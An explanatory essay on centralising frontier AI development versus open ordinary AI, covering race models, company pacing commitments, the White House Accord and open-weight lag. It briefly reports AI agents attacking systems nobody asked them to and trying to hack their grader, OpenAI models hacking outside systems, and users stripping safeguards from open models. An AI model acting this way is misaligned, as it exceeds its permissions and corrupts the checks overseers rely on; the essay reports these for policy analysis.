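# Should frontier AI development be centralised while ordinary AI stays open?

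## The proposal and what it assumes

The debate over centralising AI development is about who should build the most capable AI systems and who should have access to them. Some people think a single project, or a very small number under common control, should train all frontier models, which are the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. They think ordinary AI, meaning models and applications that add no serious ability to cause mass harm, should stay open for anyone to build and change.

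Supporters of this division worry that competition among many developers will make them careless, and that a dangerous capability, once several groups have it, will reach people who want to hurt others. Most critics also want to avoid a catastrophe, but they doubt that anyone can draw the line between the two tiers, or they fear a single centralised project more than the competition.

### How developers make and offer frontier models

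A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising a scientific paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, explains how developers make one by deep learning. They start with a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. The network processes an example from the training data and produces an output. If the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly better. After a vast number of these corrections, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Developers then refine the model in a phase called post-training, which has accounted for a growing share of recent progress.

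All this arithmetic needs specialised chips in very large numbers. The survey put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but staying at the frontier costs much more than a single training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. A competitor who can see what worked may be able to avoid some of this spending, though Epoch found the evidence from two smaller Chinese firms inconclusive.

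Spending has since grown, with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spending nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use. Regulators can also count computing power, which makes it attractive to set a compute threshold, a legal trigger that applies once a model's training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

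Weights cost a lot to make but are easy to copy. In 2023 they usually fitted into a file of less than 256 gigabytes (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, 2023). A developer can keep a finished model for internal use, as Google's laboratory DeepMind did with Chinchilla. It can grant restricted access, which means that only approved users get the model or that some functions stay blocked. Meta gave the first LLaMA to researchers case by case, but somebody leaked the weights after about a week. A developer can also sell access to the public, who send requests over the internet while the weights remain on the developer's machines, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model, as Meta did with Llama 2.

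Publishing weights differs from the other three decisions because it cannot be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls it one-directional, since a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A developer that sells access can watch for abuse, cut off a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes these options as permanently lost on release. Users can then remove the safeguards, which for the image generator Stable Diffusion took deleting a single line of code, as Seger and colleagues noted. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on material they choose. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) prefers "open-weight" because most releases leave out the training data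 and much of the code.

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors through release, theft, copying or independent development. Distillation is a form of copying in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, giving it much of the other model's ability at lower cost. The open-closed gap is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. In October 2026, Epoch estimated this gap at six to seven months for computer-security skills. A dual-use capability is one that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The standard example is finding software flaws, which people do both to patch systems and to break into them.

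### Three meanings of centralisation

People use "centralisation" to refer to three things: who trains frontier models, who may use them, and who supervises their training and use. Each can change without the others changing.

One project could do all the training and still supply the whole market through many companies, which would adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sketches this arrangement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

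The use of frontier models can also become more restricted while the number of developers stays the same. Asawa and Gonzalez observed in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that in June 2026 the US government was already restricting the deployment of models in the class of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic's rivals continued to train their own models.

The European Union has some supervision without a common project. Its 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, recommends core safety measures to developers of both open and closed models. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) described a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body that would test frontier models from the whole industry.

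If such schemes became binding, several firms would train frontier models under enforceable rules and outside inspection. This supervised competition is the main alternative to centralised development, and the two are easily confused. A good argument for inspecting frontier models, or for keeping some of them from the public, does not by itself justify having only one developer.

### The argument in five premises

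Set out in steps, the argument for the division looks like this:

1. Rivalry lowers safety. Developers who expect a competitor to overtake them test less and are less willing to pause.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread if many groups can build or copy them.
3. Openness benefits ordinary AI, so restrictions there would cost a lot and protect little.
4. Regulators and developers can tell the two tiers apart and keep them apart.
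5. The gains in safety outweigh the danger of concentrated power.

The sections that follow test these premises. Some of them are more demanding than they look.

The claims about rivalry and spread are comparative. Almost nobody proposes an unregulated race, so the argument for centralising requires that rivalry go on damaging safety even when rules bind every competitor. Researchers at Forethought think regulation could remove a good part of that damage. A single American project would also end only the race between American firms. The race with China would continue, perhaps faster than before.

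Hardly anyone disputes that openness has benefits. Tse and colleagues sort them into four groups: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and innovation, and the diffusion of power. But the premise covers only ordinary AI, and some of these benefits depend on strong models being open. A weak model is of limited help to a safety researcher who wants to examine the inner workings of the most capable systems. Similarly, Asawa and Gonzalez argue that weaker open models would avoid the safety problem but would not reduce the consolidation of power.

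The fourth premise requires somebody to sort models correctly at release, and the sorting to stay correct after users have fine-tuned the models and connected them to other tools. It also matters whether models are sorted by how close they are to the frontier or by what they can do. Tse and colleagues direct their framework at open-weight models whose capabilities in risky fields approach or match the current frontier. Seger and colleagues avoided the word "frontier" because the frontier moves. A model that could help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models have overtaken it. The proposal reserves the frontier for the central project and leaves harmless models open, so a dangerous model some way behind the frontier belongs to neither tier. Sorting errors would put dangerous models in the open tier or harmless ones in the closed tier.

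The fifth premise is a judgement about how to weigh competing considerations, and a person could accept the other four premises but reject the proposal because they disagree with this one. Forethought reached roughly that position, though it said it was very uncertain.

### Where the idea came from

Much of the reasoning goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. When he wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the large AI companies routinely published their research, and openness meant promptly releasing source code, algorithms and ideas rather than trained weights. Bostrom judged that more openness would be desirable in the near term, for the ordinary economic reason that useful knowledge would reach more people at little cost.

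The longer term looked worse because, if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, which makes the race closer. Suppose the leading team has a working system and needs six more months to make it controllable. The team can take that time if it has a comfortable lead, but in a close race the delay would let a less careful developer overtake it. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. Safety measures that reduce performance create the same problem. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it without falling behind.

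Bostrom also gave the main consideration on the other side, which is that a closer race makes it less likely that one small group captures the benefits of advanced AI. Preventing this was one of the stated motives for founding OpenAI. Some people go further and hope that many AI systems would keep each other in check. Bostrom doubted they would, partly because systems built from shared code may have the same flaw.

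Bostrom's paper describes a compromise in which a project could start open and close when the technology became critical. This resembles the present proposal, except that under the proposal, what closes depends on the kind of model rather than on timing. Bostrom also saw a drawback, since a project that can reverse its openness policy cannot credibly promise to share its results.

By 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were withholding their models' weights, citing misuse and competition, while Meta and groups such as EleutherAI and Stability AI released theirs. Opponents of the restrictions said that they stifled innovation, shut out independent scrutiny and gave a few companies control over the future of AI. Seger and colleagues granted that openness had brought large net benefits for most software and most AI so far, but argued that this record might not carry over to highly capable models.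 Publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find bugs that can then be fixed. Flaws in an AI model take longer to study, the fixes are often not straightforward, and nobody can force people who have downloaded the model to install them. The paper concluded that some highly capable models would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially", and that they might become safe to release as society's defences improved. For those models it recommended alternatives such as staged release and special access for researchers and auditors.

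The worry about races comes from Bostrom, and the case for closing some models while leaving the rest open comes from Seger and colleagues. Neither paper recommended a single builder, so centralised training needs separate support.

The argument has since hardened, and Asawa and Gonzalez describe two camps in 2026. One holds that frontier models are too dangerous to spread, and often adds that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian rivals. The other sees the safety case as fearmongering, sincere or not, that helps the large laboratories shut out competition. Asawa and Gonzalez think both camps have legitimate concerns, and want public-interest institutions with enough money and expertise to work at the frontier themselves.

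### Who builds frontier models in December 2026

Frontier development is already concentrated in a few companies. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the five developers with the most computing power are all American. The figures below, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), give each developer's capacity as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison.

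| Developer | Central estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These estimates are a year old, and the companies have kept buying. OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The rivals also depend on one another, since SpaceX now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

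The companies rank slightly differently by capability than by computing power. In late November 2026, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch's capability index, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, called the frontier "a two-horse race". Meta may also belong at the frontier. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported that in October Meta launched a family of models that it says can compete there.

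Epoch's definition of a frontier developer also includes laboratories that have fewer resources but are still globally competitive, such as the leading Chinese ones. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the Chinese developer Z.ai makes GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of computer-security skills. Z.ai would still be free to publish its next model if all five American developers merged.

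## How competition between developers affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the claim that rivalry makes developers careless. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and calculates how much safety each would give up to win. The model is crude, but it separates the features that make a race dangerous, and the number of teams is only one of them.

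### The race model

A number of teams, n, compete to build an AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

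The range μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team gains one point by dropping every precaution, which is a small advantage if capabilities differ by up to ten points and an overwhelming one if they differ by at most a tenth of a point.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival winning. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

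Teams may not know anybody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. In that case, all the teams are in the same position, so an equilibrium is a level of safety that they could all choose without any team wanting to change its own. To find it, we compare what one team would gain and lose by cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε.

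The team gains by winning more often. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have come second by less than ε, which has probability ε/μ. This probability doesn't depend on the number of teams, because adding teams makes a close finish more likely but makes this team less likely to be the runner-up, and the two effects cancel. The team's own win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth the difference, se. The total gain is ε × se/μ.

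The loss comes from the races that the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. In those races the chance of disaster has gone up by ε, so the loss is ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, and s = μ/(ne). Safety cannot go above 1, which makes the full result:

s = min(1, μ/(ne))

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula for two or more teams, written as μ/(en) when μ is less than en, and 1 otherwise. The table gives the equilibrium safety when μ = 1. The probability of disaster is 1 minus that figure.

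| Teams | e = 1 | e = 0.4 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

At the maximum enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 80%. But the formula depends only on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as safe as two teams with an enmity of 1, and halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. Merging teams is therefore one remedy among several. Armstrong and colleagues also list building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

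In the model, a lone team chooses total safety because it has no rivals to overtake. This is weaker support for centralised development than it seems, because the model assumes that any team can have perfect safety whenever it likes and that rivalry is the only reason to accept less. A real developer may not know how to make its system safe, however slowly it works, and it may hurry for reasons other than competition.

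### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues then gave the teams more information, which increased the danger. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(ne − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams have room to be careful, while weak teams cut corners because the extra risk only affects them if they win, which is unlikely.

If every developer knows the others' capabilities, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. The leader can choose a level of safety equal to its lead divided by e. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking. This quantifies Bostrom's later point about the comfortable lead.

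With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% for two teams, and from 80% to 83% for five, whether each team knows only its own capability or all capabilities are public. More teams with less enmity can still face roughly the same risk as fewer teams with more enmity. Five teams at e = 0.4 face a 68% risk if each knows only its own capability and 60% if all capabilities are public, while two teams at e = 1 face 67% in both cases.

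More competitors can even reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the paper's formula gives a risk of about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Even so, according to the paper, dividing teams would be useful only in very specific situations.

AI companies today are closest to the version of the race model in which capabilities are public, because anyone can compare their released AI models on benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI are level at the top, and the race model, taken literally, predicts a safety level of zero when the lead is zero. Neither company has given up all precautions, so the race model must be missing something important.

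The race model leaves out any competitive benefit from safety, although customers may refuse an unreliable product and engineers may prefer a careful employer. Its race also happens once and has a single winner, while real companies release new AI systems every few months and can observe and copy each other in between. The model includes no regulator. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, though criminals could misuse a system from a company that is behind.

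Later writers have mostly kept the assumption that racing developers give up some safety to gain an advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites several who do, including Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024). The assumption is plausible for safety measures such as a long test or a delayed release, but less obvious for those that win customers or staff.

### The race to the top

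Anthropic's founders counted on this second kind of practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explains what he calls a "race to the top". A company shows that a responsible practice is compatible with commercial success, and this puts pressure on its rivals to copy it.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the media.

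One case of copying happened in public. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with the same sort of access as an employee. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) recorded at the time that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that this was a great idea and that "we will do the same". This exchange could not happen in the race model, because a developer would treat a rival's added precautions only as a chance to get ahead.

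The recruitment story relies on Amodei's own account, and his company has an interest in it. He also concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real" and that his strategy has a built-in tension, because the leading company has the most influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example draws others into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which is a poor trade if even the best current practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which gives rivals a false idea of the practice's importance.

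Safety practices are also likely to be easiest to copy when they take the least time. Giving an evaluator a desk in the office need not lengthen a training run, but waiting two months before using a new model delays the next one. The race to the top may therefore encourage inspection and disclosure more than precautions that slow a company down.

### What the companies have done

Even so, both leading companies have held models back. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns. Reuters identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended. Altman said the day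 after the halt that the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If competition were simply a race to the bottom on safety, we would not expect this from two closely matched companies.

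Other conduct fits the model better. The day after OpenAI halted its rollout, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, pairs this report with Altman's announcement the same day that OpenAI would delay its stock market flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time.

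AI developers have a poor record of keeping their safety promises. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control highly capable AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note press reports that the company never gave the team the 20% of its computing power it had pledged. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics of the company cited in a public statement that November, according to The Next Web.

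Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Anthropic, acting alone, has adopted a 14-day wait. This gap is perhaps the clearest sign of competitive pressure. The Straits Times attributes it to the need to balance safety against investors' demands and the pace of the race. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and says the company may extend it.

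Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Anthropic's offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI is improving itself in earnest. Waits of 14 days per generation would total 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of competition. Several of the delays followed security incidents and widespread public alarm, which would have made a monopolist more cautious too. Investors, or a government in a hurry, could also push a monopolist to move faster. The evidence supports a modest version of the first premise, in which rivals do slow down by weeks on their own but have not taken the longer delays that one of their leaders thinks necessary.

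### Rules that slow everyone

In the race model, every team would be better off under a rule that bound them all. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team wins one race in five, and the winner's AI works only one time in five, so each team's expected payoff is 0.04. If a rule held the same five teams to total safety, with the same enmity between them, each would still win one race in five, but the winner's AI would always work, so the expected payoff would rise to 0.2.

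Any one team would still want to break the rule, because at total safety a small cut in precautions would gain it five times as much as it lost. Besides a promise, the arrangement needs inspectors who can detect such a cut and a penalty that removes the gain.

This helps to explain why fierce competitors would ask to be restrained. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that, on a single day around the start of December, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits.

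Amodei had made his first detailed proposal in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet.

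He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Today's models are far more informative. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment research.

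The September essay set out three steps:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

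In November Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit, which is the 60- to 90-day wait, would reduce the reward for a narrow lead because the leading company could not immediately use its new model to pull further ahead. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

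This would be supervised competition. If it worked, it would deliver much of what the first premise promises from centralised development.

### The White House Accord

The United States has a much weaker agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were the chipmaker Nvidia and the five American developers with the most computing power: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

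Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor should check them too. Fourth, a committee of independent board members should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

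The Accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Its text says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the Accord as the answer to the problem. He had already said, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that safety was up to the developers and that the fears were becoming a "panic".

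The four layers could make carelessness easier to detect, which any stronger agreement would need. But the Accord doesn't change the model's reward for cutting corners, because nothing in the layers makes a company wait, and a company that ignores its auditor risks only embarrassment. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the dynamics of the race.

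### Who should write the rules

AI companies that ask to be regulated invite suspicion. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies may want to secure their position and keep out new competitors.

People who favour strict regulation make a similar complaint. Noah (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would impose Anthropic's existing practices on everybody else.

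Karpf is especially sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn as much as the engineers beside them, the money comes from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose accounts it audited before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

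This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators, and it also applies to the Accord's outside auditors. It is weaker against Amodei's full proposal, because he wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. Karpf's argument supports giving inspectors public funding and legal authority.

Some details of the November essay also count against the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he says complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite on both points. Still, rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends them to, because large companies can pay for audits that would bankrupt a newcomer. Limiting the rules to frontier models would reduce this problem, as few newcomers can afford to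 train one.

### Rivalry between states

The race between countries is the hardest to control, because American law does not bind Chinese developers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine the view that a country, usually the United States, should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals. They identify four assumptions behind this view: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other country is racing or is likely to.

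On this view, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a score of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These scores only rank the outcomes. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these payoffs are wrong because racing endangers the winner too. The winner could lose control of its AI, or a small group could use an obedient AI to seize power. A rival that expected to lose might start a war to prevent it. Rapid change could set off a chain of breakdowns in society, or people could gradually hand over decisions to AI until they lost control. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the rest. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could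 dominate the others.

Suppose these considerations reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. A country that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too, since it gets 3 instead of 2.5, but one that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Agreements, inspection and deterrence can change these expectations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and note that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race.

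They wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way. That claim is harder to defend now, at least for the United States. Trump said in September 2026 that the contest with China would have a winner and a loser. The two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump did not want to cooperate much further. He asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" and gave America's lead as his reason.

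Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI, because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Amodei rejects a halt to development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States has room to slow down, especially if it keeps its controls on chip exports. The race model supports his view, because it finds that when capabilities are public, the leader's safety rises with the size of its lead. A large American lead is therefore a reason to take more precautions.

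Merging the American companies to win the race against China would leave fewer competitors, but they would probably be more hostile, since governments may fear each other's success more than companies do. In the model, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 and two national projects with an enmity of 1 both settle on a safety level of 0.5, so a merger that raised enmity this much would not improve safety.

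## How frontier capabilities spread and what slows them

The second premise of the argument for centralising is that dangerous capabilities spread if many groups can build or copy them. They can spread in five main ways. A developer may publish a model's weights, or a thief may take them. A rival may distil the model, or build an equally good one independently. A group may also train a model across many small sites that inspectors do not notice. A single project would block some of these routes and hardly affect others. Most existing countermeasures only delay the spread, so the length of the delay matters.

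### Why capabilities spread even if nobody shares them

If every developer kept its weights secret and no thief ever got in, capabilities would still spread, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars in computing, which buys a number of operations that depends on the price of hardware. Those operations produce a performance p that depends on how efficient the algorithms are:

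p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both improve as chips get cheaper and researchers find better algorithms.

The improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same spending also buys a better model than before, which benefits the biggest spenders too (the performance effect).

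Suppose that three developers can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million, and that the cost of any given capability falls tenfold every two years. Costs fell roughly this fast after OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 for at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If a dangerous capability costs $1 billion today, the first developer can afford it now, the second in two years and the third in four. By then, all three developers can have the dangerous capability, although the first is still ahead because its $1 billion buys what would cost $100 billion today.

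Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first among the largest spenders and then spread. Society's ability to prepare depends on the time in between, so they want governments to oversee the largest developers and learn early what their models can do. These developers could also use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biotechnology, where attackers may have too great an advantage for a better model to help defenders much.

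For a two-tier system, this means more and more developers will be able to train dangerous models that are no longer at the frontier.

### How far open models lag behind

The gap between open and closed models shows how long the delay lasts in practice. Epoch AI measures general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis in May 2026, the average lag since January was four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

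For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which it would have matched the best closed model. Epoch used a generous test, recalculating the index many times from resampled benchmark results and counting the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the gap would be six months instead of four. The 8-point gap on the index also suggests a longer delay, since Epoch says the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and 8 points at that rate is about seven months of progress.

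Britain's AISI tested models' computer-security skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. In July 2026 it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models in simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that network as a closed model almost seven months older. These results put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

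AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true gap on these tests may be slightly smaller.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported Epoch's figure of six to seven months for computer security, which is the lag of GLM-5.3 on a separate index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general figure, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka took each open-weight model's score and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind.

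| Measurement | Skills | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Computer security | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

These figures differ partly because they measure different skills. An open model can be close behind the frontier in mathematics but further behind in hacking. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no computer security tests, so Epoch added 34 to build the specialised one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning, tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

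The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had reached 93 days, just because 29 days had passed. An average over several months, like Epoch's, smooths out these jumps, while AISI's figures come from comparing particular pairs of models.

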